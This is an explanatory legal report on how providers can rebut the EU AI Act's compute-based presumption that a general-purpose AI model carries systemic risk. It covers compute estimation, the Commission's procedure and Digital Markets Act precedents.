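# Rebutting the presumption of systemic risk for general-purpose AI models with benchmarks and other indicators

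## What does EU law presume about models trained with very large amounts of compute?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and one of its chapters covers general-purpose AI models, which include large language models such as OpenAI's GPTs, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, explains that the law regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The most capable models are classed as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Their providers, meaning the companies or other bodies that develop them and place them on the EU market, have heavier duties than other providers.

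Capability is hard to measure directly, so the Act starts from the amount of arithmetic used in training, which developers can count. If training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, single calculations on numbers in a computer's standard format), the law presumes that the model is among the most capable and places it in the systemic-risk class. The provider may then try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model is an exception.

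### Models, benchmarks and training compute

Point 63 of *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other systems and applications. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before any market release.

That definition contains no number, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a working threshold. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Developers use roughly this much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The Commission calculated the training compute of eight models with between 600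 million and 3.8 billion parameters, and got figures from 7.5×10^22 to 6.5×10^23 FLOP. Some models above the threshold are excepted. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, because it does one narrow task. The Guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on them.

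A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The tasks might be several hundred chemistry questions with known answers, or bugs in real software with automated tests to check each fix. The score is usually the share of tasks that the model gets right. Every model faces the same tasks, so scores can be compared, but they also depend on which prompts and tools the tester gives the model and how much text it may produce before it answers. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for adjusting these conditions to bring out what a model can do.

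Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training. A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that the training process adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the computer first calculates the model's prediction (the forward pass) and then works out how to change each parameter so that the prediction improves (the backward pass). The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about four. This gives the rule of thumb that the European Commission adopts in its Guidelines for large models of the standard "dense" kind, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token:

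C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, C is 6 × (4×10^11) × (1.5×10^13) = 3.6×10^25 FLOP, more than three times the threshold. The same model would have crossed the threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens, while a model a quarter of its size would need nearly 17 trillion.

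A provider can also calculate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. One of the Commission's examples uses a chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, 10,000 such chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over 23 days.

Neither method yields an exact figure. The Commission accepts any method of estimation if the provider judges the result accurate to within 30%, so a model with an estimate of 8×10^24 FLOP might have actual compute just above the threshold. Deciding which compute to count also takes some judgement. The threshold applies to *cumulative* compute, which includes fine-tuning (further training after the main run) and the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten,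 the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Compute used to test the finished model does not count, nor does compute used to train a larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model learned to imitate.

### From compute to classification

The European Commission's *Article 51*, in the version consolidated as of 27 July 2026, sets out two ways to classify a model as having systemic risk. Article 51(1)(a) covers models shown to have high-impact capabilities by suitable technical methods, including "indicators and benchmarks". Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission may decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact, considering the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. This decision is called a designation, and it can apply to a model regardless of its training compute.

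Under Article 51(2), a model whose cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities", which is the condition for the first route to classification as a model with systemic risk.

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in ..." general-purpose models. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning through the products and services that other firms build on a model.

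The law therefore presumes capability from compute, then classifies the model by its capability. The first step is an empirical generalisation, which may hold for most models and still be false of a particular one. The second is a legal rule that a model with high-impact capabilities "shall be classified" as posing systemic risk. Recital 111 bases this rule on the view that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities. (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before a law's articles. They explain the law's purpose and guide courts in interpreting it, but do not themselves create duties.) Neither step requires anyone to find that the model has caused harm or to estimate how likely it is to do so.

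The definition of high-impact capabilities in Article 3(64) is also relative. It compares a model with the most advanced models instead of setting a fixed level of skill, and the European Commission expects the required level to change as capabilities grow. The threshold of 10^25 FLOP in Article 51(2), by contrast, stays the same until it is amended. Suppose the leading developers come to use a hundred times that amount, and a smaller company then trains a model with 1.5×10^25 FLOP. The smaller company's model is presumed to match the leaders' models but may not actually do so, and rebuttals matter most in cases like this.

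The presumption can also apply to a company that modifies an existing model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, anyone who uses more than a third of a model's original training compute to modify it becomes the provider of the modified version. If the original was classified as posing systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities.

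The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change these rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lists its amendments in order and goes from Article 50(7) directly to Article 56(6), so Articles 51 to 55 remain as first adopted. In Article 3, it revised the definition of a "safety component" and added definitions of two sizes of company, but did not alter the points quoted above. The deadlines it postponed concern high-risk AI systems, which the Act covers in a separate chapter, and do not affect how models are classified.

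### Why a presumption, and why an initial one

A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion that the law accepts unless someone proves otherwise, and it determines who has to bring the evidence. For example, many legal systems presume that a married woman's husband is the father of her child, but will accept proof that he is not. A speed limit, by contrast, is a fixed rule, so a driver who exceeds it cannot escape the fine by proving that the road was empty and the car under perfect control.

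Under the AI Act, the provider bears the burden of rebutting the presumption. Article 52(2) allows it to submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, "exceptionally", does not present systemic risks although it meets the condition for classification. If the provider submits nothing, the model remains classified as presenting systemic risk. The Commission does not first have to show that a model trained with 3.6×10^25 FLOP is capable.

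Compute is a practical starting point. The European Commission notes in its Guidelines that providers can estimate it fairly easily, and that it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in a single number. Developers also plan large training runs and allocate the hardware in advance, so they can know before training begins that a model will exceed the threshold. Capabilities become clear later, and recital 111 acknowledges that people may understand their full range better only after a model is on the market. A law that relied on capability tests alone would therefore have no basis for imposing duties during training. The drawback is that compute will sometimes misclassify a model, and the Commission itself calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

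The drafters seem to have expected the compute threshold to become outdated. Recital 111 describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", based on the state of the art when the Act entered into force. It calls for "an initial threshold", which the EU should adjust as algorithms and hardware improve and should supplement with benchmarks and indicators. It adds that thresholds, tools and benchmarks should be strong predictors of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. A benchmark that measures only a narrow skill, however accurately, would not obviously meet that standard.

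Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks and indicators when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does so through delegated acts, which are measures the Commission adopts under powers granted in a law. They take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects within three months (or six, if either asks for more time). The European Union kept this power when it rewrote the procedural rules in 2026. The consolidated text of Article 51 still has the original threshold of 10^25 and names no benchmark or score, so a provider that wants to show by testing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones cannot look up the relevant test in the Act.

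### What classification costs a provider

All providers of general-purpose models have some duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, they must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Classification adds the duties in Article 55, of which there are four:

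- **Model evaluation.** The provider must test the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", in the wording that Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave dangerously.
- **Risk assessment and mitigation.** The provider must assess and reduce possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use.
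- **Incident reporting.** The provider must track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Commission counts serious security breaches here, including the theft of a model's parameters.
- **Cybersecurity.** The provider must protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

The European Commission expects providers to assess and mitigate risks throughout a model's lifecycle, not only before release. In its Guidelines, the Commission takes the lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run, which builds the model's general abilities, and to continue through all later development and use.

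Developers who release their models openly also lose their exemptions for any model in the systemic-risk class. Article 53(2) otherwise frees them from the two documentation duties if they publish the model's parameters and architecture, along with information on its use, under a free and open-source licence. Those based outside the EU are otherwise also exempt from appointing a representative there. The duties on copyright and the training summary apply to open-source developers in either case.

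Providers can demonstrate compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out specific measures. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, reports that most of the relevant providers have signed it. Providers that do not sign have to explain to the AI Office how their own measures satisfy the law, and can expect more requests for information. Signatories do not get a legal presumption that they comply. Only harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, could provide one. The European Parliament notes that the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026.

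Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is therefore EUR 15 million for any company with a turnover below EUR 500 million, and EUR 300 million for a company with a turnover of EUR 10 billion. These fines apply to all providers of general-purpose models, but a provider in the systemic-risk class has more duties it could breach, starting with the duty to notify the Commission that its model has met the threshold. The Commission can also require a provider to mitigate risks or recall a model from the market. It has held these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026.

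### What a rebuttal has to settle

A provider that wants its model out of the class faces three separate questions. The first is what it must show. It might try to prove that the model trails the most advanced ones, or it might make the different claim that the model poses no systemic risk for some other reason. The second is what evidence could show this, since a provider may know which claim it needs to establish and still lack a benchmark or forecast that would establish it. The third is who checks the evidence. The Commission decides, but the provider knows the model best and will usually have run the tests itself. Developers normally want their models to score well, but a provider contesting its classification has a reason to want low scores.

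## What must a provider prove, and how is the decision made?

Suppose a company plans to train a dense model with 150 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. By the 6 × P × D rule, training will take 6 × (1.5×10^11) × (2×10^13) = 1.8×10^25 FLOP, which is 80% above the threshold. The company expects the model to be good but clearly weaker than the best available, and wants to avoid the duties in Article 55. The European Commission's *Article 52* (consolidated version as of 27 July 2026) sets out the procedure for contesting the classification. Paragraphs 30 to 42 of the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it intends to apply that procedure.

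### Notifying the Commission

The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission expects developers to estimate training compute before the large pre-training run. If the company settles its plans on 5 March 2027 and starts training on 1 April, the notification is due in March, before the model exists. With 10,000 chips of the kind in the Commission's example, running at half their peak speed, the model would cross the threshold around 24 April and finish training in mid-May.

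The notification must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the company calculated it, including any approximations. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the company submits it through EU SEND, an online platform for confidential documents. If the estimate had been 9×10^24 FLOP, the company would not have to notify yet. It would still have to track its compute during and after training, since later fine-tuning could take the total over the threshold.

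At present only compute triggers the duty to notify, either the total used for a new model or the amount another company uses to modify a model already classified as having systemic risk. The European Commission confirms in its AI Act Service Desk FAQ that it does not expect notifications for models below 10^25 FLOP.

If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model when it finds out, and the duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition. The provider also loses the chance to submit arguments with the notification.

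### Two arguments for an exception

The European Commission recognises two kinds of argument against classification. In a capability argument, the provider contends that its model does not, or will not, match the most advanced models. Systemic risks are by definition specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model without those capabilities cannot pose them. In a risk argument, the provider concedes that its model is as capable as the most advanced models but contends that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason.

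The capability argument does not fit neatly with the wording of the Act. Article 52(2) applies to a model that "meets the condition" in Article 51(1)(a), which is having high-impact capabilities. Read literally, it allows only the risk argument, because a provider that denies the capabilities is denying that its model ever met the condition. The Commission avoids this problem by letting providers contest the presumption itself. This seems right, since a provider could otherwise never rebut the presumption, but it is only the Commission's interpretation.

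Our company would presumably choose the capability argument. The Commission gives no example of a risk argument that would succeed. Whether limited use or evidence of low risk could support one depends on the rest of Article 3(65) and the designation criteria in Annex XIII.

### The test and the evidence

The provider has to produce the evidence. For a capability argument, the European Commission will assess whether the provider has presented "sufficiently substantiated arguments manifestly calling into ...". The EU's Digital Markets Act uses very similar wording for a presumption about large online platforms.

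It is unclear how demanding this test is. Calling a presumption into question takes less than disproving it, which suggests a fairly low bar. But the doubt has to be manifest, so a provider whose case depends on a long dispute about test conditions would probably fail. If the company's model trails the leaders by 25 percentage points on each of ten broad benchmarks, the doubt looks manifest. If it trails by four points on six of them and matches the leaders on the other four, the presumption may well be false, but the evidence does not make that plain.

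Article 52(2) sounds stricter because it requires the arguments to "demonstrate" that the model does not present systemic risks. The Commission uses the "manifestly" test only for capability arguments, so a provider making a risk argument apparently has to meet the Act's own standard. That may be harder, since the provider must prove that a whole class of risks is absent.

As for evidence, the Commission says a provider should include what it knows at the time of notification about the model's actual or expected capabilities, including benchmark results. Our company has no model to test in March, so it would have to submit forecasts, for example from scaling analyses, which extrapolate from smaller training runs. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe:

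- the model's architecture, number of parameters and number of training examples
- the methods used to select and process the data and to train the model
- the types of input and output the model will handle, such as text or images
- the tools it is likely to use and its context length, meaning how much text it can take into account at once

These details let the Commission judge whether a low score or forecast is plausible. Two models with the same training compute can differ considerably if one was trained on better data. A model that does poorly on its own may do much better with a search engine and the ability to run code. Some of the details on the list may therefore not help the provider's case.

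The Commission does not specify which benchmarks to use, how far behind a model must be, or which models count as the most advanced. It does say that it will compare the model with the most advanced models "at the time of notification". It would thus compare the company's model, finished in May, with the best models of March. Two months may not matter much, but a provider that notifies a year before release could lose a good argument that its model lags behind, because the best models will probably have improved by the time its own comes out.

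The European Commission will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Our company's model, at 1.8 times the threshold, is better placed than a competitor's at 50 times. More compute generally makes a weak model less likely, so it is reasonable to demand stronger evidence from the competitor. But how far a model exceeds the threshold reveals little about how it compares with the leading models. If those are trained with 5×10^26 FLOP, our company has used less than 4% of their compute, which is surely more informative than the fact that it exceeded a threshold set in 2024 by 80%. The Guidelines allow this comparison, since the Commission will also ask whether the model's compute indicates that it is among the most advanced.

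### Why safety measures do not count

A provider can contest the classification only if its model would pose no systemic risk even without safety measures. Such measures commonly include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering what users send and receive, and restricting access to some features. The European Commission rejects the argument that these mitigations, whether existing or planned, remove the systemic risk. According to its FAQ, a mitigated model still presents "(acceptable)" systemic risk.

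This rule makes sense because the Article 55 duty to mitigate risks applies only to models in the systemic-risk class. If mitigation took a model out of the class, that duty would end, and the provider could then remove the filters that had justified the exception. Mitigations also fail, because users find prompts that get around refusals, and anyone who downloads an open model or steals a closed one may be able to fine-tune the refusals away. The provider's mitigations still count towards its duties under Article 55.

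The case is less clear when a safety measure determines what the model is able to do. Suppose a developer removes virology papers from the training data, and the finished model lacks the information to help anyone make a pathogen. This could count as a mitigation, or as one of the "specific characteristics" that Article 52(2) allows a provider to rely on. The Commission asks about data curation because it affects capabilities, but does not explain where curation ends and mitigation begins. Asking how the model would behave without the measure does not help much, because no version trained on the removed papers exists.

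A sensible test might be how easily someone could restore the missing ability. A refusal that a few hours of fine-tuning would undo should not count in the developer's favour, but a gap in knowledge that only another large training run could fill probably should. Even such a gap would not be enough to rebut the presumption. A model that lacks knowledge of virology but matches the leading models in programming, mathematics and everything else probably still has high-impact capabilities, and the developer would also have to rule out other systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks.

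### How the Commission decides

The Commission decides whether to accept the provider's arguments and must give reasons either way. If it intends to reject them, it first sends the provider a draft decision. The provider can then respond and can see the Commission's case file, except for confidential material and business secrets. The Commission derives these rights from Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, on good administration.

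Neither Article 52 nor the Guidelines set a deadline for the decision. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains detailed procedural rules, but only for model evaluations and fines. A provider facing a fine has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages plus annexes, but a provider contesting its classification is not guaranteed any such period. Some of the regulation's general provisions may still help such a provider. For instance, when the Commission sets a time limit under the AI Act, it must consider whether the provider will be able to exercise its right to be heard, and it may extend the limit on request.

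The Commission can also decide in stages. Article 52(2) ties the arguments to the notification, but the Commission says in its FAQ that it may consider information providers send later. It also says that its decision may reflect uncertainties in the evidence and set conditions for a future reassessment. Our company could therefore submit forecasts in March and real test results in June. The Commission might wait for the results, or reject the forecasts as too uncertain and indicate what evidence would change its mind.

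Under the EU treaties, a provider that disagrees with a rejection would normally have two months to ask the General Court to annul it, and could then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Going to court does not in itself suspend the decision. EU judges tend to allow the Commission some latitude in complex technical assessments. They check whether the facts are accurate and the evidence supports the conclusion, but do not usually repeat the assessment themselves, so a provider cannot rely on them to make up for a weak submission.

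### What happens before and after the decision

Filing arguments does not suspend a provider's duties. In the European Commission's interpretation, the duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition for classification. For our company, that is around 24 April, when the training run passes 10^25 FLOP. If the Commission accepts the arguments on 1 July, the duties end on the day it informs the company, but acceptance does not cancel them for the preceding weeks. If the company had skipped its risk assessment in May, it would still have broken the rules.

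Without this rule, any provider could postpone its duties by filing even a weak argument. But the rule is hard on a provider with a strong case, particularly because the Commission has no deadline. If a decision took a year, a company might bear the full cost of compliance while its model was selling best. Early notification gives some protection. The company files in March and the duties start in late April, so a quick acceptance could spare it those duties entirely. But the Commission would then have to decide using only forecasts.

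After the Commission accepts a rebuttal, the company must notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the company learns that the information it gave was substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission may then reverse its decision. Even without such a change, it can still designate the model under Annex XIII.

The duty to notify again could become important because developers often improve their models long after the first release. The European Commission treats every version that a provider derives from the same large pre-training run as the same model, even if the provider markets it under a new name. Suppose a provider obtains an exception in July and releases an upgrade in November, with further training that brings its scores close to those of the leading models. The provider could not treat the upgrade as a different model, and would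 have to tell the Commission that the facts behind the July decision have changed.

### Could the exception become the rule?

Under Article 52(2), a model above the threshold can avoid classification only "exceptionally". However, the number of providers with a good argument for an exception depends on how far the most advanced models have moved ahead while the threshold has stayed the same. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months. The Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, though experts and EU governments had urged it to.

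If 40 models exceed 10^25 FLOP and only ten are among the most advanced, the other 30 all seem to have a capability argument against the presumption. What is meant to be an exception would then cover three-quarters of the models above the threshold.

The Commission could treat the word "exceptionally" as a limit and demand stronger evidence as the number of claims grew. Article 52(2) gives this reading some support because it refers to a model's "specific characteristics". If a model lags only because its developer could not afford as much compute as the leaders, the reason is hardly specific to it, since many other models lag for the same reason. But this reading would keep some models classified as having systemic risk even though they do not meet the Act's own definition of high-impact capabilities. It seems better to read "exceptionally" as the drafters' expectation that the presumption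 would rarely fail. If it fails often, the Commission can raise the threshold under Article 51(3) instead of making individual providers meet a stricter test.

Under a relative standard, a model can also fall outside the definition without becoming any safer. A model that can help people carry out cyberattacks in 2026 can presumably still do so in 2028. Attackers might by then prefer a better model, in which case the older one would add little to the risk. That is plausible if the better model is equally easy to obtain and misuse, but less so if it has strong safeguards and the older one is free to download.

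Uncertainty about the standard may be inherent in the law. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act institutionalises uncertainty about systemic risk instead of resolving it, which makes systemic risk a flexible and uncertain legal category. A provider preparing a rebuttal also has the practical problem of finding out what the most advanced models can do, since it will mostly have to rely on what their developers publish. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, notes that providers' own criteria still partly determine what counts as "frontier". If the leading developers test their models under different conditions, or do not publish some results, a smaller company may be unable to tell exactly how far behind its model is.

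### What can the provider of an ageing model do?

Suppose a different model does match the leaders in 2027. Its provider accepts the classification and files no arguments. By 2029 the model is far behind, but customers still use it, and the provider wants to end its duties under Article 55.

Article 52 contains no clear procedure for this. Arguments under Article 52(2) belong with the notification, which the provider sent two years earlier. Article 52(5) allows reassessment only of models that the Commission has designated under Article 52(4). The provider of a designated model can request reassessment six months after designation if it has "objective, detailed and new reasons", and can try again six months after an unsuccessful reassessment. The Commission must take the request into account but need not reassess the model. It does not have to consider such a request from the provider of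 our ageing model, because that model was classified through the presumption rather than by designation.

A provider that never contested its classification would have to ask the European Commission to use its discretion. The Commission's willingness to consider later information might help, but the FAQ mentions this in connection with contested classifications. A provider that had filed arguments in 2027 and lost might at least have a decision stating the conditions for reassessment. This gives providers a reason to file arguments with every notification, even when they expect to lose, which the drafters probably did not intend.

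The provider could also decide for itself that the classification has lapsed because the model no longer matches the most advanced ones, but this would be risky. The model's training compute is still above 10^25 FLOP, so the presumption still applies, and a mistake could lead to a fine. Releasing an updated version would not give the provider a new chance to submit arguments, because the Commission would treat it as the same model. Raising the threshold above the model's compute would help, but the provider has no control over that. The Commission could largely solve the problem by announcing that it will consider reassessment requests for any model in the class, which Article 52 does not appear to prevent.

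### Has anyone tried?

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that any provider has filed a rebuttal, or that the Commission has accepted or rejected one. The Commission also does not appear to have published the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52(6) requires.

The AI Office seems to have a working view of which models count as having systemic risk. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler also infers from the requests that the AI Office expects providers to have already checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk.

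Although there are no public cases, a provider may have contested a classification informally and then dropped the matter, since the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first tool of choice. Other providers may have had no reason to act yet, because those that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This grace period can extend to newer releases from the same pre-training run.

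The public might also never learn of a successful rebuttal. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but nothing in Article 52 requires it to publish its decisions on rebuttals. Once the list appears, outsiders could compare it with public estimates of training compute to find large models missing from it. But they could not be sure whether a model was missing because the Commission had accepted a rebuttal, because the provider had failed to notify the Commission, or because the estimate was wrong.

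## How have similar presumptions been rebutted under the Digital Markets Act?

No provider is known to have rebutted the AI Act's presumption, so the nearest precedents come from the Digital Markets Act (DMA). This 2022 EU law imposes duties on "gatekeepers", large platform companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers. It presumes that a large enough company is a gatekeeper, but Article 3(5) lets the company argue that it is an exception. The Commission has accepted such arguments for several services, including Gmail, Bing and iMessage, but rejected them for TikTok.

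The presumption applies if the company offers the same service in at least three member states and had either an EU turnover of at least EUR 7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years or an average market value of at least EUR 75 billion in the last one. The service must also have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three years.

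These numbers stand in for three requirements that are not numerical. The company must have a significant impact on the EU market, its service must be an "important gateway" between businesses and their customers, and its position must be entrenched and durable. To rebut the presumption, a company has to show that it fails one of these requirements even though it meets the thresholds. The AI Act similarly uses training compute to stand in for capability, and much of its wording is the same:

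| | DMA, Article 3(5) | AI Act, Article 52(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | "with its notification" | "with its notification" |
| What the company submits | "sufficiently substantiated arguments to demonstrate" an exception | the same words |
| Limiting word | "exceptionally" | "exceptionally" |
| Grounds | the circumstances in which the service operates | the model's "specific characteristics" |
| Test for the arguments | whether they "manifestly call into question" the presumption | almost the same words, but only in the Commission's Guidelines |
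| Next step if they pass | the Commission may open a market investigation | no investigation stage |

### Why TikTok's arguments failed

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, submitted its arguments to the Commission on 3 July 2023. The Commission rejected them two months later and designated ByteDance as a gatekeeper. ByteDance sued, but the General Court (2024) dismissed the case in *ByteDance v Commission*.

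ByteDance argued that it had no significant impact on the EU market, because its EU turnover was below EUR 7.5 billion and most of its market value came from China. The court answered that the thresholds for turnover and market value are alternatives, so missing one is not enough to rebut the presumption. It added that ByteDance could use value created in China to expand in Europe, and had not shown that anything prevented this.

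ByteDance also argued that TikTok was not an important gateway because its users could be reached elsewhere. About 82% of them also used Instagram, and 77% used Facebook. But its data showed that on every platform it listed, more than 65% of users also used two others. If such overlap were enough for an exception, almost no social network would be a gateway, although the DMA expressly covers social networks. The figures also did not measure how much time people spent on each platform.

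ByteDance also argued that, unlike Meta and Alphabet, it had no "ecosystem" of connected services. The court found that ByteDance had asserted this without describing how its services related to one another. In any case, TikTok had 125 million EU users in 2022, nearly three times the threshold and about half as many as Facebook or Instagram, so the lack of an ecosystem had not stopped it growing. Its growth also undermined the claim that imitators such as Meta's Reels made its position insecure.

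In court, ByteDance said that TikTok had only 5% to 10% of the combined users of nine large platforms. The court refused to consider this figure because ByteDance had not given it to the Commission. The court also said the comparison was wrong because some of the platforms, such as YouTube, belonged to a different category of service.

The Commission was also wrong to dismiss EU turnover and advertising revenue as irrelevant, because both could in principle support a rebuttal. The court still upheld the decision because ByteDance's evidence was too weak even with these factors included. For example, its advertising data contained no information about businesses that reach customers through ordinary videos.

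### How high is the bar?

The General Court describes the standard of proof as high. A company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that its arguments call the presumption into question. Raising doubts or offering prima facie evidence (evidence that looks sufficient at first sight) is not enough. But the company does not have to disprove the presumption conclusively, and the Commission cannot demand "excessive or unrealistic steps". The evidence must relate directly to the presumption, but it need not be numerical.

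ByteDance has appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. At the hearing on 12 May 2026, it argued that it only had to call its gatekeeper status into question, not disprove it (Crofts, 2026, *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*). On 15 October, Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the Court, proposed dismissing the appeal. His opinion is not binding, and the Court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

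Schrepel (2026) analyses the opinion in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*. He is a critic of the DMA and has questioned its legality elsewhere. By his account, Biondi keeps the "high degree of plausibility" standard and explains that arguments must be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". Biondi also thinks the Commission must open a market investigation when a company meets this standard, although the DMA's wording is only that it "may".

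The General Court derived its high standard from two words in the DMA, "exceptionally" and "manifestly", but Biondi calls the Court's use of "exceptionally" "unfortunate". If the Court of Justice agrees, the standard will rest mainly on "manifestly", which does not appear in Article 52 of the AI Act. A provider could then argue that the Guidelines set a higher standard than the Act does. The Commission would presumably reply that the Act requires a provider to "demonstrate" its case, and that this standard is no lower.

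### Which rebuttals succeeded?

The Commission accepted some rebuttals at first review, without a market investigation. Others needed several more months:

| Service | Outcome | Date of decision |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail, Outlook.com, Samsung's browser | accepted at first review | September 2023 |
| Bing, Edge, Microsoft Advertising, iMessage | accepted after a market investigation | February 2024 |
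| X (social network) | accepted after a market investigation | October 2024 |
| TikTok, Messenger | rejected at first review | September 2023 |

In *ByteDance v Commission*, ByteDance said that the Commission had immediately accepted arguments that "clearly and comprehensively" showed a service was not a gateway. According to ByteDance, the Commission opened an investigation when the arguments manifestly called the presumption into question but did not settle the matter. The General Court did not decide whether this distinction was correct, because it made no difference to TikTok's case.

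Microsoft's rebuttals for Bing and Edge are the best-documented successes. Both services were much smaller relative to their largest competitors than TikTok was. Bing accounted for 3.6% of search-engine activity and was 25 times smaller than Google Search. Edge accounted for 5.8% of browser activity and was ten times smaller than Chrome. TikTok was half the size of the largest social networks.

Opera, a Norwegian company with a competing browser, challenged the decision on Edge, but the General Court dismissed its case on 2 September 2026. The court's press release, *Digital Markets Act* (2026), confirms that the Commission could rely on Edge's low usage compared with other browsers. Edge had many users in absolute terms, but PPC Land's *Opera loses Edge gatekeeper case* (2026) reports that the court saw no reason to give this number priority over other considerations.

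Opera rightly pointed out that Edge comes installed on Windows computers, where it accounted for 20% to 30% of browsing time, much more than its share across all devices. The court held that the overall share was the right measure because the DMA's category is web browsers in general. It also found that Microsoft's advantages had not brought Edge close to Chrome even on Windows. Microsoft's control over Edge was limited too, because the browser depends on Blink, an engine (the software that displays web pages) managed by the Chromium project.

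The market investigation produced evidence that Microsoft could not easily have supplied itself. The Commission questioned competing browser companies, website owners and developers, among others. According to PPC Land, fewer than a third of the business users and other participants considered Edge important or crucial. The court also held that the Commission must use its own powers to establish the relevant facts rather than rely only on what the company submits.

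Less is public about the evidence on iMessage. The General Court's press release *Digital services* (8 July 2026) reports that Apple challenged the Commission's classification of iMessage as a messaging service under the DMA, even though Apple's rebuttal had succeeded. The court found the challenge inadmissible because the classification alone imposed no duties on Apple.

### What could an AI provider learn from these cases?

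These decisions interpret the DMA, so any lesson for AI models is an inference from the similar wording, which a court might not accept. In *ByteDance v Commission*, the General Court refused to apply competition-law precedents on late evidence because the DMA was a different legal framework with its own strict rules. An AI provider could make the same argument against applying DMA precedents. Still, the Commission seems to have borrowed its "manifestly" test from the DMA and will probably consider these cases when applying it.

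Edge is the most encouraging precedent for a provider arguing from its model's capabilities. Edge exceeded a fixed threshold but was far behind the leading browsers, and the Commission gave more weight to the gap. A model trained with 2×10^25 FLOP may be in a similar position if the best models are much more capable. The TikTok case suggests that a moderate gap would not be enough, particularly if the model is improving quickly.

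A provider also needs evidence that distinguishes its model from the most advanced ones. Showing that its model invents facts and fails at some simple tasks does not help if those models do the same. ByteDance's evidence that TikTok users also use Instagram had the same weakness, because users of almost every social network also use others. The provider must also make the comparison that the law sets. Opera could not limit the comparison to Windows computers, and an AI provider probably could not limit it to medical questions, because the AI Act compares models with the most advanced general-purpose models.

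The provider should submit its best evidence before the Commission decides, because a court might refuse to consider anything that the Commission never saw.

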